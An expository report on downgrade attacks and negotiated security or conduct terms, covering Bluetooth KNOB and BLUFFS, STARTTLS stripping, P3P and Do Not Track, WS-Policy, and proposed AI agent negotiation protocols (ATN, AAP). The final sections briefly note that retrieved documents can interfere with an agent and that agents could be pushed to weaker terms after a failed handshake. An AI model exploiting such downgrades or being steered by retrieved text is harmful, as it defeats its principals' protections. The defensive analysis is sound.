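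A key of $N$ bytes has $2^{8N}$ possible values, so each extra byte multiplies an attacker's work by 256. The last column of the table assumes an attacker whose equipment can try every 7-byte key in a week.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | $2^{8} = 256$ | About two billionths of a second |
| 7 bytes | $2^{56} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | One week |
| 16 bytes | $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | About $9 \times 10^{19}$ years |

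### The KNOB attack

Antonioli and colleagues showed that an attacker within radio range could make two devices agree on an encryption key with only 1 byte of entropy, an attack they named KNOB (Key Negotiation of Bluetooth). Suppose a phone and a headset both support 16 bytes. The phone proposes 16, the attacker changes the number to 1, and the headset accepts. The attacker then replaces the headset's acceptance with a counterproposal of 1 byte. The phone accepts because the message appears to come from a headset that supports no more than 1 byte. Both devices then reduce their key to 1 byte of entropy, which leaves the attacker 256 keys to try. The attacker does not need to know the link key or to have been nearby when the devices paired.

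Like a browser facing an old server, the phone cannot distinguish an attack from poor hardware, but it already shares a secret, the link key, with the headset. The two could have used this key to authenticate the negotiation, as the researchers proposed. This would also have avoided the circularity in TLS's closing check, because the link key keeps its full strength whatever session key length the devices negotiate.

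To test real devices, the researchers modified the Bluetooth firmware of a Nexus 5 phone so that it changed its own messages as an attacker in the middle would have. This was cheaper and more reliable than intercepting radio signals. They tested 21 devices with more than 14 different chips, from makers including Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Apple. Every chip accepted a 1-byte key except Apple's W1, used in AirPods, which refused anything below 7 bytes. In one test they decrypted a file sent between two phones. Their tools could not carry out the attack in Secure Connections, Bluetooth's strongest mode, but the researchers inferred from the standard that it would work there too.

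Nobody was clearly responsible for refusing a short key. The standard left the decision to "the application" without defining the term. In practice the chip handled this, and it reported to the operating system only that encryption was on. The operating system could query the chip for the key length, but the standard did not require it to, and the applications the researchers tested never checked. A user with a 1-byte key would therefore have seen an ordinary encrypted connection.

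Earlier reviewers had largely missed the problem. According to Antonioli and colleagues, a 2017 survey by the US standards agency NIST discussed the key negotiation but treated it as a risk only if one of the two devices was malicious, and did not consider an on-path attacker.

### The seven-byte minimum

The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), the industry body that maintains the standard, responded in August 2019 by recommending a minimum key length of 7 bytes and adding a test for it to its qualification programme. Its notice announcing the change, *Key Negotiation of Bluetooth*, explained that the attack was hard to carry out because the attacker had to block and replace messages from both devices within a narrow time window, each time the devices switched on encryption. The SIG knew of no malicious use of the attack.

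According to Texas Instruments, which makes Bluetooth chips, the formal correction to the standard requires, rather than recommends, a minimum key length of at least 7 bytes, and requires every chip to let the operating system read the key length.

The new minimum of 7 bytes matched that of Bluetooth Low Energy, a separate form of Bluetooth for low-power devices. Antonioli and colleagues had preferred to fix the length at 16 bytes and abolish the negotiation. They pointed out that 7 bytes is the key length of DES, an old encryption standard that people had already broken several times by trying every possible key.

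A minimum key length of 7 bytes prevents an attacker from finding the key while the devices are still connected, but the negotiation remains unauthenticated, so an attacker can still push two devices that support 16-byte keys down to 7 bytes, record what they send and search for the key later. Antonioli (2023) estimated in *BLUFFS* that the search would take one to several weeks on commercial equipment, or one to several days for a well-funded attacker.

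Searching for the key is a lot of work for one conversation, but the BLUFFS attacks make it more worthwhile by forcing a device to use the same weak key in one connection after another, so a single search can unlock all of them. Antonioli tested the attacks on 18 devices with 17 different chips and found that the protection against KNOB did not stop them, because the protected devices still accepted 7-byte keys. The attacks worked much less often when both devices supported Secure Connections, succeeding on two of the eleven chips tested in that mode.

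In response, the Bluetooth SIG recommended that devices that can always use the strongest mode refuse keys shorter than 16 bytes. It also recommended that devices record whether they had paired using Secure Connections and, if so, end any later connection that did not use it. This record lets a device detect that its partner previously supported stronger security.

The negotiation was still unprotected in 2026. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (*Small Leaks Sink Great Ships*, 2026) used software to search a formal model of Bluetooth for attacks. They found that repeatedly downgrading one device could greatly reduce the work of recovering even a full-length key, and reported the weakness to the SIG.

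### STARTTLS: encryption that an attacker can remove from the list

Mail servers pass messages to one another over SMTP, a protocol designed in 1981 without encryption. An extension called STARTTLS, introduced in 2002, lets two servers switch to TLS. The receiving server first lists its features in plain text. If the list includes STARTTLS, the sending server can request encryption, and a TLS handshake begins. If the list doesn't include it, the sending server usually treats the receiver as lacking encryption and delivers the message in plain text.

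An attacker therefore only has to remove or garble one word. The signatures and transcript checks in TLS cannot help, because the TLS handshake never starts. If the attacker lets the handshake start and then makes it fail, many senders deliver the message in plain text. This resembles the browser fallback that POODLE exploited, except that the sender drops encryption entirely instead of using an older version of the protocol.

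Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, looked for signs that STARTTLS commands were being altered in transit. On April 20, 2015, they scanned the public internet from the University of Michigan and found about 8.9 million mail servers, of which 4.6 million completed a STARTTLS handshake. Many mail servers repeat an unrecognized command in their error message, so the researchers could sometimes see what had arrived when they sent "STARTTLS". Usually the server repeated the word correctly, which showed that it had received the command but did not support it. In 5,756 cases, something on the way had changed the word, nearly always to a row of Xs.

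They then looked for the same damage in the feature lists that servers sent back, and found 35,649 more affected servers. The total of 41,405 was probably too low, because only about 14% of the servers that failed the handshake repeated the command back, and the scan could not detect equipment that deleted the word or changed it only in outgoing mail.

To estimate how much mail this affected, the researchers worked with Google to measure what share of each country's mail to Gmail came from the affected addresses during one week in April 2015. The share was 96% for Tunisia, 26% for Iraq, 25% for Papua New Guinea, 24% for both Nepal and Kenya, 23% for Uganda and 20% for Lesotho. Denmark's share was 3.7%.

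The row of Xs matched a documented feature of Cisco security products, which removed STARTTLS to inspect mail for harmful content, so these figures do not establish that anyone was spying. The researchers could not tell whether Cisco equipment was responsible in each case. The affected networks included those of companies, internet providers, banks, universities, hospitals and airports. Whatever a network owner's reason for removing STARTTLS, the mail then crossed the internet in a form others could read, and Cisco did not warn administrators about this in its documentation.

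Email could also lose encryption without any interference. In October 2014, the encrypted share of mail leaving Gmail fell from 73% to 50% within days, and it was lowest on the day researchers disclosed the POODLE downgrade attack. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that administrators had made mistakes while trying to disable SSL 3.0. The administrators had apparently turned off encryption altogether, and they had little reason to notice because mail kept arriving.

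### Publishing the policy in advance

Before connecting, the sender needs a way to check that the receiver supports encryption and to identify the correct server. Mail servers in 2015 rarely checked certificates, so an attacker who falsified DNS, the internet's address records, could redirect mail to a different server that offered encryption.

MTA-STS, a standard published in 2018, addresses both problems. A domain announces in DNS that it has a policy and publishes the policy over HTTPS. Azad's *MTA-STS Example* gives a sample policy that names two permitted mail servers, requires encryption and lasts for two weeks. A sender that supports MTA-STS fetches the policy and stores it. If STARTTLS is missing the next time the sender connects, it holds the message back instead of sending it in plain text.

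The web uses a similar method called HSTS. A website tells the browser, over an encrypted connection, to use only encrypted connections to that site for a stated period. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a study of email encryption, describes a proposal to have mail programs remember similar rules, called "latches" because later connections to a server would have to be at least as secure as earlier ones.

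However, a stored policy cannot protect the first contact. An attacker who is already present can block the DNS record or the website that holds the policy. The sender then finds no policy and treats the domain like the many others that have never published one. Missing information still looks like missing support, but only at first contact instead of with every message, so the problem matters little between servers that exchange mail daily. A server that writes to a domain once a year may make a first contact each time, because the old policy has expired. Browser makers reduce this problem for HSTS by shipping a built-in list of sites that require encryption.

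DANE, another email standard, closes the gap differently. The domain publishes its mail server's expected key or certificate in DNS and signs its DNS records with DNSSEC. Those signatures can also prove that a record does *not* exist, so an attacker cannot delete a record and pretend it was never there. The sender needs no stored information from earlier contact, but the domain has to use DNSSEC and the sender has to check the signatures. Studies cited by Durumeric and colleagues in 2015 found DNSSEC on fewer than 0.6% of .com and .net domains.

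Few domains use MTA-STS either. URIports, a company that monitors email security, reports in *MTA-STS adoption* that 2,975 of the million most popular domains (0.3%) published a policy at the start of 2024 and 7,377 (0.7%) at the start of 2026. Azad reports 0.3% in a larger scan of about 5.5 million domains. These counts do not measure the share of mail that is protected, since a domain such as gmail.com receives far more mail than most.

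Agents could use the same approach for rules of conduct. If a company publishes a signed statement that its agents always log their messages, another agent that receives a list of rules without logging has a reason to stop negotiating.

### What a floor costs

Requiring a minimum level of protection makes some connections fail, even when nobody is attacking them. In spring 2019, Linux developers added a 7-byte minimum for Bluetooth encryption keys, and some people's mice, keyboards, headsets and game controllers stopped connecting. The maintainers of the stable versions withdrew the change in June. They wrote that they wanted to get "people's machines working properly again" in a notice that Sacilotto de Souza (2019) forwarded to Ubuntu's developers as *Revert "Bluetooth: Align minimum encryption key size…"*.

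Some of these failures came from how developers had written the check. Holtmann (2019), in the Linux patch *Bluetooth: Fix regression with minimum encryption key size alignment*, explained that older and newer devices start encryption differently, so one central check could not handle both. The patch moved the check to a later stage of the connection.

A similar fault appeared six years later. In a bug report opened by Tashkinov (2025), *Multiple Bluetooth devices cannot be paired under Linux 6.14.4*, one log shows Linux rejecting a game controller that had a full 16-byte key. Linux had answered the controller about three milliseconds before the chip reported the key length. The developer fixed this by having Linux assume the minimum length whenever the real one was unknown. The controllers worked again, but only because Linux in those cases assumed the key was long enough instead of checking.

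Microsoft added a 7-byte minimum for Bluetooth key length to Windows in August 2019 but left it off by default. In its tests, some Bluetooth hardware stopped responding or pairing when the minimum was on. Microsoft recommended the setting to people who handled sensitive data in places without physical security. With the setting on, Windows also rejects a key shorter than the one the same devices used before, treating the drop in length as a sign of an attack.

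For email, a strict floor would once have made many domains unreachable. In April 2015, about 82% of popular domains with mail servers supported STARTTLS, and only 35% of those had set it up so that a sender could verify the server. A sender that insisted on encryption would have failed to reach nearly one in five of these domains, and one that also insisted on verifying the server would have failed to reach about seven in ten. Few people would accept a mail service like that, so an administrator who turned on the requirement would soon have turned it off.

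Optional encryption also did some good. Between January 2014 and April 2015, the encrypted share of mail arriving at Gmail rose from 33% to 60%, without owners of older servers having to change anything. Encryption that an active attacker can remove still protects mail from someone who only listens, and listening to many connections is easier than tampering with them. It therefore made sense for email to begin without requiring a minimum level of protection.

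This argument is weaker for a 1-byte Bluetooth key. Plain-text email isn't presented as encrypted, but Bluetooth devices reported that encryption was on even when an attacker could find the key within 256 tries. Rejecting such a key would have disconnected some old devices, but accepting it gave their owners almost no protection.

Compatibility is also a poor reason to send plain text to a server whose owner has already committed to encryption. MTA-STS and DANE require encryption only for domains that opt in, so mail to older servers still gets through. If a domain publishes a policy and its encryption later breaks, it stops receiving mail from senders that follow the policy. MTA-STS therefore has a testing mode, in which senders still deliver the mail and can report any failures, so the domain's owner can fix them before making encryption compulsory.

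## P3P, Do Not Track and WS-Policy: software that negotiated rules of conduct

A party can break a promise about conduct without any message showing it, whereas a failed TLS handshake is visible in the messages. A visitor's software sees what it exchanges with a website, but not what the site's owner later does with the data. Between 1997 and 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, worked on three systems that ran into this problem. P3P and Do Not Track were for privacy on websites, and WS-Policy was for programs that call one another over the internet. All three are close precedents for agents that negotiate rules of conduct. The two privacy systems failed without anybody tampering with a message.

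### P3P: from bargaining to a published notice

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) began as a proposal for people's software to negotiate with websites over the use of their personal data. Paul Resnick, who co-chaired a W3C project for labelling web content, made the proposal in June 1996 at a workshop of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* (Cranor, 2002) reports that some privacy advocates there warned that such a system would also need laws and enforcement.

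The first designs allowed several rounds of offers and counteroffers. A draft protocol from the W3C (1998) provides for counterproposals from the user's software and lists codes for ending the negotiation without agreement. W3C's *Protocol Outline* describes a single-round version, in which the site made all its offers at once. The browser either returned the identifier of the offer it accepted or left the site.

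The working group then dropped negotiation. Cranor, who worked on the standard, explains that this let site owners use P3P without adding software to their servers. Browsers could also show people a site's practices without evaluating them. The change had a legal benefit too. According to a W3C presentation, a patent dispute with the company Intermind had stalled the project for a year. A law firm then found no risk of infringement, because P3P 1.0 included neither negotiation nor data transfer.

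The W3C (2002) standard, issued that April, was therefore a format for notices. Each page had one policy, which Herman (2002), in *Future Versions of P3P*, called "take-it-or-leave-it". An attacker had no list of options to trim, but users could not ask for better terms.

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the system with a customer called Claudia, who visits an online shop. Her browser looks in a standard place on the site for a file that shows which policy covers which page. It then fetches the policy, which lists the data the shop collects, how it uses them and who receives them, and compares it with Claudia's preferences. At the checkout, the shop asks for her telephone number. Claudia has set her browser to warn her about such requests, so it shows her a message and she decides whether to continue.

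The P3P specification forbade false or misleading policies, but it had no technical means of making a site follow its policy. Cranor and colleagues left enforcement to laws and the industry's own programmes.

### Internet Explorer and the short codes

Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, was the first major browser to use P3P. It used P3P to filter cookies, the small pieces of data that sites store in a browser to recognise it later. The browser relied on a compact policy, a string of three- and four-letter codes that a site could send with a cookie. For example, one code meant that the site might keep data indefinitely, and another meant that it used data for telemarketing.

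Few users changed the browser's default setting, which rejected any cookie from a third party, such as an advertising network, that came without a compact policy. It also rejected third-party cookies whose codes indicated that they collected identifying data without giving users a choice. This minimum standard gave advertisers and site owners a strong reason to send codes, but no reason to make sure the codes were true.

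For *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) visited 55,636 web addresses in August 2010 and obtained compact policies from 33,139 sites. Most of the addresses came from the records of a search engine that had collected P3P policies. There were too many privacy policies to read by hand, so the researchers wrote software to find errors that were visible in the codes alone.

| Error in the compact policy | Sites | Share |
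|---|---|---|
| Contains codes that do not exist | 3,839 | 11.6% |
| Lacks required codes | 6,402 | 19.3% |
| Declares analysis of individual users, but not the data this needs | 3,977 | 12.0% |
| Declares marketing contact with users, but no contact details | 3,899 | 11.8% |
| Any error, including rarer kinds | 11,176 | 33.7% |

Some sites made several of these errors. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that the standard required alongside the codes.

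A P3P policy lists what a site does, and anything unlisted counts as something the site does not do. A site that leaves out every code for types of data is therefore declaring that it collects none. Deleting an entry from a compact policy makes a site look stricter without changing its conduct.

In 2010, Facebook's compact policy had only two codes, both about how it would handle disputes, which implied that it collected no data with its cookie. In 2009, the researchers had found a single invalid code there, "HONK". Amazon's 2010 policy was also a single invalid code, "AMZN". Internet Explorer accepted both 2010 policies because it searched only for combinations of codes that it classed as unsatisfactory. It ignored unknown codes and did not check whether required ones were missing. It accepted about 99% of all the compact policies, including nearly 98% of the faulty ones.

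Many of the faulty policies were copies. Microsoft's own support site recommended an incomplete policy to work around a fault that made the browser treat part of a site's own content as a third party's. The researchers found that exact policy on 2,756 sites. A technical blog recommended another, advertised as enabling a cookie "to survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it.

The blog's version contained none of the errors the software looked for, so the researchers compared it by hand with the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found no written policy at 15 of the sites, and the written policies at the other 15 did not match the codes. A browser that checked for errors would have rejected Microsoft's version but accepted the blog's. Leon and colleagues still recommended such checks, but acknowledged that site owners might respond with errors that are harder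 to detect.

Their figure of 34% includes sites whose errors were typing mistakes and leaves out sites whose policies were well formed but false, so it does not measure how many sites were dishonest. Six domains that hosted many sites accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies, and the share of domains with errors was 24%. The researchers concluded that most errors came from owners who wanted to get past the filter and did not consider whether their codes were accurate.

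### Do Not Track: a request that sites could ignore

P3P relied on sites to describe themselves, while Do Not Track let users make a request. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Cranor (2013) wrote that the discussions about such proposals reminded her of the 1990s discussions that led to P3P.

The Do Not Track signal was a single digit that the browser added to each request for a page or image. A 1 meant that the user preferred not to be tracked, and a 0 meant that the user allowed it. If the user had made no choice, the browser sent nothing. The final specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, such as sites with different owners, and keeping, using or sharing those data elsewhere.

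The design let a site negotiate in a limited way by publishing its tracking status, asking the user for an exception that the browser would remember, or refusing access until the user agreed to tracking. However, the text did not require a site to do anything about tracking when it received a 1. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) describes practices for complying with the request, but only as ones to which a site "may claim adherence". A site that ignored the signal without claiming adherence broke no agreement.

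The system therefore depended on advertisers and site owners choosing to cooperate, and a dispute over a default setting damaged that cooperation. Microsoft turned the signal on in the quick setup of Windows 8 and Internet Explorer 10. In September 2012 Roy Fielding, one of the editors of the W3C text, changed the Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The Apache developers disabled this change a month later. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, left the W3C group after Microsoft's announcement. *Privacy Preference Signals* (2021), a history of such systems, cites the bureau's departure as evidence that the signal threatened the industry's business.

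The W3C text requires browsers to leave the Do Not Track signal off until the user chooses it, because the signal does nothing by itself and sites will respect it only if they believe a person set it deliberately. If browsers send it by default, a site cannot tell whether the user cares. Fielding's change did not make this distinction either, so it also discarded the requests of people who had chosen the setting themselves.

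This is a good argument about a voluntary signal, but it also shows how weak such a signal is. People who never open their browser settings may dislike tracking too, but under the W3C's rule their browsers sent no request for them. Advertisers lost little by honouring the signal while few people sent it, but they stood to lose much more once a major browser sent it for everyone who accepted the quick setup.

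Microsoft reversed its default in April 2015. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but too few sites acted on it. The W3C group closed in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari that March because an unusual setting makes a browser easier to recognise, so sending the request could help sites track people. Mozilla later removed it from Firefox.

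### Global Privacy Control: a request with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which appeared as an unofficial draft in 2020, is technically much like Do Not Track. The browser automatically tells each site not to sell or share the user's data. The main difference is that GPC has legal force in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to opt out of such sales and sharing, and the state's regulators require companies to treat the signal as a use of that right, so companies are not free to decline it.

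On September 9, 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that failed to honour GPC (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2025). The largest penalty in the following months was a $2.75 million settlement with Disney, which California's attorney general announced on February 11, 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* (2026) describes Disney's failures to apply opt-outs across all devices and services linked to a customer's account.

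Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the complaint accused Disney of recognising a GPC signal only on a specific device. If customers used an opt-out switch in one of Disney's services, it applied only to that service on that device, even when they were logged in. If they used a web form, Disney stopped sharing data through its own advertising platform, but other advertising companies with code in its sites and apps continued to receive data. Disney acted on each request but allegedly applied it more narrowly than the law required, so a check of whether the company recognised opt-outs at all would have missed the problem.

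In March 2026 the state's privacy agency fined PlayOn Sports, which runs ticketing and media services for school sports, 1.1 million dollars. According to White & Case's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues $1.10 million fine* (2026), the company had sold and shared personal data without giving people an effective way to opt out. *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights* (Burstein, Hutnik and Donahue, 2026) reports a further fine of more than 375,000 dollars against Ford. California's two privacy regulators imposed more than 4.22 million dollars in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). These three cases account for nearly all of that total. The total is small for companies of this size, but no regulator could have penalized a company for ignoring Do Not Track alone.

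At its meeting on August 6 and 7, 2026, the California agency voted unanimously to begin formal rulemaking on opt-out signals, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The new rules would name GPC as an example of a valid signal.

Even a binding signal needs enforcement. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* lists non-working opt-out tools as the most common violation. Companies had installed ready-made links and forms without connecting them to the tracking software on their sites, so tracking continued after browsers sent opt-out requests. An encrypted connection would have protected those requests from tampering but would not have stopped the tracking. Regulators can detect some of these failures by sending an opt-out from a browser and recording which advertising companies the page contacts afterwards. This test does not show what a company does with data already on its own servers.

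### WS-Policy: matching lists of alternatives

WS-Policy lets two parties compare lists and settle on common terms, which the finished version of P3P did not. It applies to web services, programs that call one another over the internet, often across company boundaries. The W3C's *Web Services Policy 1.5 – Framework* (2007) defines a policy as a list of alternatives, each a set of assertions, such as a requirement to encrypt messages. The calling program, or client, must choose exactly one alternative and satisfy all its assertions.

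Suppose the supplier's service offers two alternatives, signing with encryption and signing alone, and the manufacturer's client accepts the same two. To intersect the policies, the software compares each of the service's alternatives with each of the client's and keeps the compatible pairs. Under strict matching, two alternatives are compatible only if every assertion in each has a counterpart of the same type in the other. Here, each of the supplier's alternatives is compatible with the same alternative on the client's list.

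Strict matching prevents the software from discarding an obligation that only one side wants, which would happen if it intersected obligations one by one. If the manufacturer's only alternative includes deletion of its drawings and the supplier's policy does not mention deletion, the software finds no compatible pair and the two sides reach no agreement.

Lax matching is more permissive because it skips any assertion that a policy's author has marked as ignorable. The mark means that the two programs can work together even if the other side does not act on the assertion. Suppose the supplier's service adds an ignorable assertion that it keeps a copy of every message. Strict matching fails unless the client's policy also mentions copies. Under lax matching, the two policies match and the client may never consider the copies. The supplier decides which of its assertions to mark, so it can choose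 which of its disclosures a lax client will overlook.

The W3C's primer on WS-Policy suggests that a client could try strict matching first, then lax matching if that finds no match. This fallback is more limited than the browser retries that POODLE exploited, because it relaxes only the treatment of assertions marked as ignorable.

The basic procedure compares types of assertion but not their details, so it would match two requirements for human approval with different thresholds unless developers had added special rules for that type. It can also wrongly reject a match. *XML Rewriting Attacks* (2008) describes a service and a client that specify different methods for adjusting how long to wait before resending data. The methods might be compatible in practice, but the software cannot recognise this, so the two programs never interact.

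WS-Policy also does not rank its alternatives, so the standard does not treat signing with encryption as better than signing alone. Under the looser version of Nego, which returns every option that both sides accept, a client that ends up with signing alone has not been downgraded. Policy authors can also create weak alternatives without noticing. If they mark encryption as optional, the software expands the policy into one alternative with encryption and one without.

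The W3C text describes two ways for an attacker to exploit such lists. The attacker can remove every alternative except the weakest, which may have no security requirements, or replace the whole policy with an older, weaker one from the same provider. The W3C advises clients to reject policies that the provider has not signed. This stops the removal, because the signature no longer matches the shortened list, but does not by itself stop the replacement, because the provider's signature on the old policy is still genuine. The text therefore also advises providers to retire old and weak alternatives. A client can also protect itself by leaving the weak alternative off its own list, so that a policy cut down to that alternative produces no match.

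*Verifying Policy-Based Security for Web Services* (Bhargavan, Fournet and Gordon, 2004), written before the W3C finished the standard, describes tools that automatically check whether a set of security policy files meets its stated goals despite an active attacker. These tools can find a badly written policy, but a client also needs to know that the policy it receives is the right one.

*A Survey of Attacks on Web Services* (Jensen, Gruschka and Herkenhöner, 2009) observed that clients usually fetched policies over the ordinary web or by email. An attacker could send a client a false network address and a false policy that required little or no security. The client would then communicate with the attacker without protection, even though its software supported strong protection. The survey advised clients to check that policies were authentic, but noted that no standard method existed and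 that the two sides would already need some trust between them. Clients were therefore most vulnerable at first contact, as mail servers that use MTA-STS are.

### Proving who made a promise

A signature shows that a policy came from the provider and that nobody has changed it, but not that the provider will follow it. The W3C lists this as a separate threat and gives the example of a provider that publishes a privacy notice and then discloses private information. It advises clients to discard any alternative containing an assertion they cannot verify from the messages they receive, and advises authors not to create such assertions.

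This advice works for encryption and signatures, which the client can check itself. It would leave little to negotiate if applied to rules of conduct, because the manufacturer cannot tell from the supplier's messages whether the supplier keeps logs, has a human approve large orders or deletes the drawings afterwards. The values that AI agents would declare under the Agent Alignment Protocol, a recent proposal, are just as hard to verify from messages.

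Signatures can still help indirectly, because a signed promise is evidence. Herman noted that P3P 1.0 had no way to prove that a communication had taken place, and listed signatures from privacy seal providers among the features a future version might add. Such a signature is only as reliable as the provider's checks. Of the 391 compact policies sent by sites with a seal from the certification company TRUSTe, 134 contained errors that software could find. Leon and colleagues inferred that TRUSTe did not review compact policies when it issued its seals.

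Evidence is also of little use unless someone is willing to act on it. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. That January a lawyer's proposal was circulating for a compact policy that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra code meaning roughly "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a W3C mailing list that a site using it would still be making a statement about its practices, and that many people expected the FTC to consider this deceptive. By 2010 thousands of sites were sending false machine-readable policies, but the FTC had not acted against any company for doing so. California's regulators have at least made some companies pay for broken opt-outs.

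A party can also rely less on the promise. Internet Explorer's strictest setting blocked all cookies, whatever codes came with them, so a site gained nothing from a false policy. The setting also stopped some sites from working properly. Similarly, a manufacturer that doubts whether a supplier will delete its drawings can send only the drawings for the parts it has ordered.

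## Agent Trust Negotiation and the Agent Alignment Protocol: two proposals for agents

An AI agent cannot check another agent's promises about data or human approval any better than a browser could check a P3P policy. Two proposals would still have agents exchange declarations before starting work. Agent Trust Negotiation (ATN) combines the two declarations into one set of terms and gives both agents a signed record. The Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP) compares the agents' declared values and reports whether they are compatible.

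Agent Trust Negotiation (ATN) and the Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP) are individual proposals, not standards. *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a format in which anyone can submit a proposal to the IETF. In June 2026 the IETF still listed it as an individual draft. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless they are replaced, and this one was due to expire on 30 November 2026. AAP's developer, Mnemom, publishes it as open-source software.

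### What an agent declares in ATN

ATN begins after one agent has found another and confirmed its identity. Each operator publishes an index of its agents at a fixed address on its website, with links to three signed documents for each agent. The capability manifest lists what the agent is willing to do and on what conditions. The delegation chain shows who authorised it. The provenance attestation describes the software, the language model and the machine it runs on. The handshake then produces a fourth document, the session receipt, which records what the two agents agreed.

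A manifest describes each capability in a fixed set of fields. For reading data, these include the permitted actions, the datasets, the number of requests per minute, the regions where the data may be held, and the maximum cost. Other fields specify whether the agent may contact outside services, call on other agents, or keep anything after the session. The manifest can also list preconditions that the other agent must meet before using the capability. Somoza's sample manifest requires human approval to execute a task and names the website that issues the approval.

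Each capability also points to a published definition by address and hash. If two agents both list "data-read" but point to different definitions, ATN treats them as different capabilities and leaves both out of the agreement. This reduces the risk that two matching lists describe different promises.

Manifests also contain refusals, such as a statement that the agent will not move money or process personal data. Somoza argues that operators have an incentive to advertise their agents' abilities broadly. A signed refusal gives them a reason not to overclaim, because it becomes evidence against them if the agent breaks it.

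Each link in the delegation chain is a signed grant, for example from a company to a department or from the department to its agent. The other side must check every signature and expiry date, and that each grant is a subset of the one before. The draft makes checking for revoked grants optional. Its own example is hard to reconcile with the subset rule. An organisation lets a department deploy agents and delegate, and the department then lets its agent read data and execute tasks. Those rights do not appear in the organisation's grant, so software that compared the two lists of rights word for word would reject the chain.

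Every part of the provenance attestation is optional. It can include hashes of the language model and of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The hashes show what the operator had deployed when it made the attestation, but Somoza acknowledges that they do not prove the agent is still running it. They also would not detect the kind of interference in *Nothing Breaks*, because a retrieved document changes neither the model nor the system prompt.

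### The four messages

The agent that opens the handshake is the initiator, and the other is the responder.

1. **Hello.** The initiator lists the versions of ATN it supports, gives the addresses and hashes of its three documents, and requests certain capabilities for a stated time and purpose.
2. **Offer.** The responder checks those documents, combines the two manifests and sends the resulting terms, along with references to its own documents.
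3. **Accept.** The initiator sends back the terms it agrees to.
4. **Receipt.** The responder signs a record of the terms and of the hashes of all six documents, and the initiator adds its signature.

The sender signs each message and includes a timestamp and a random number so that an attacker cannot reuse an old message. The signed messages also include a hash of each manifest, so an attacker cannot substitute an older, weaker manifest from the same operator. This kind of substitution was one of the threats to WS-Policy.

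An initiator can respond to an offer with a counter-offer that revises its request. The draft limits a handshake to two counter-offers, four round trips and 30 seconds. A handshake without counter-offers takes two round trips, so one with two counter-offers reaches the four-round-trip limit.

These limits stop one agent from wearing another down with endless proposals, but they also leave no time for a person to review unusual terms, so the principal has to decide beforehand what the agent may accept. The limits apply only to a single handshake. The draft has no rule about how often an agent may start again or whether it may ask for less protection when it does. An agent could therefore still fall back to weaker protection after a failed handshake, as browsers could before the POODLE attack.

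The two manifests also largely determine the terms in ATN, so a counter-offer can change only which capabilities the initiator requests, for how long and for what purpose. In this respect ATN is closer to the list matching in WS-Policy than to bargaining.

### Combining two manifests field by field

A capability enters the agreement only if both agents list it under the same name and definition and neither has refused it. The agents then combine it field by field:

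- For actions, datasets, regions and hours of use, they keep only what both manifests allow. If nothing remains in one of these fields, they drop the whole capability.
- For numerical limits, such as requests a minute, response size, session length and cost, they take the lower number.
- For settings that run from loose to strict, they take the stricter one. Calls to outside services, for example, can be free, limited to listed destinations or forbidden.
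- For preconditions, they take the union, so both sides' preconditions apply.

Somoza illustrates most of these rules with an agent that wants to read another agent's data.

| Field | Initiator requests | Responder offers | Agreed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read, list, search | Read, list | Read, list |
| Datasets | Public and internal | Public | Public |
| Requests a minute | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
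| Regions | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | US, EU |
| Effect on the data | Read only | Read only | Read only |
| Calls to outside services | Listed destinations only | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Maximum cost | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

For the fields in the table, the agreed terms are never looser than either agent's own manifest. An agent can therefore tighten the other's terms but not loosen them.

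ATN's combination rules also give each negotiation a single right answer, which negotiations over conduct usually lack. The rules are an attempt to define, for permissions, the Nego function from the formal definition of downgrade resilience. Both agents can run the same calculation on the same signed manifests, so an initiator can check the responder's offer instead of trusting it. The rules combine each field separately, so no one has to rank full logging against human approval.

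The ordered settings also avoid the phrasing problem that arises when one party writes "may keep a copy" and the other writes "must not keep a copy". ATN has one field for keeping data, with the values "none", "session only" and "durable", and the agents take the stricter value no matter how their principals would have worded the rule.

### Why preconditions are united

Preconditions are the closest thing in ATN to obligations, and as with obligations, the agents keep all of them only if they take the union of both agents' preconditions. With a union, if only the manufacturer's manifest requires human approval for orders, the requirement still applies, and a supplier that cannot provide approval cannot use the capability.

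This is the most important rule for terms of conduct, but Somoza illustrates it least. Neither the worked example nor the two sample offers contain any preconditions. The draft would set up public lists of standard names for capabilities, refusals and several settings, but not for preconditions. It also does not explain what happens when two preconditions have the same name but different values. If one side requires human approval above 5,000 euros and the other above 50,000, applying both means requiring approval above 5,000, but software that merges the two lists could keep either figure.

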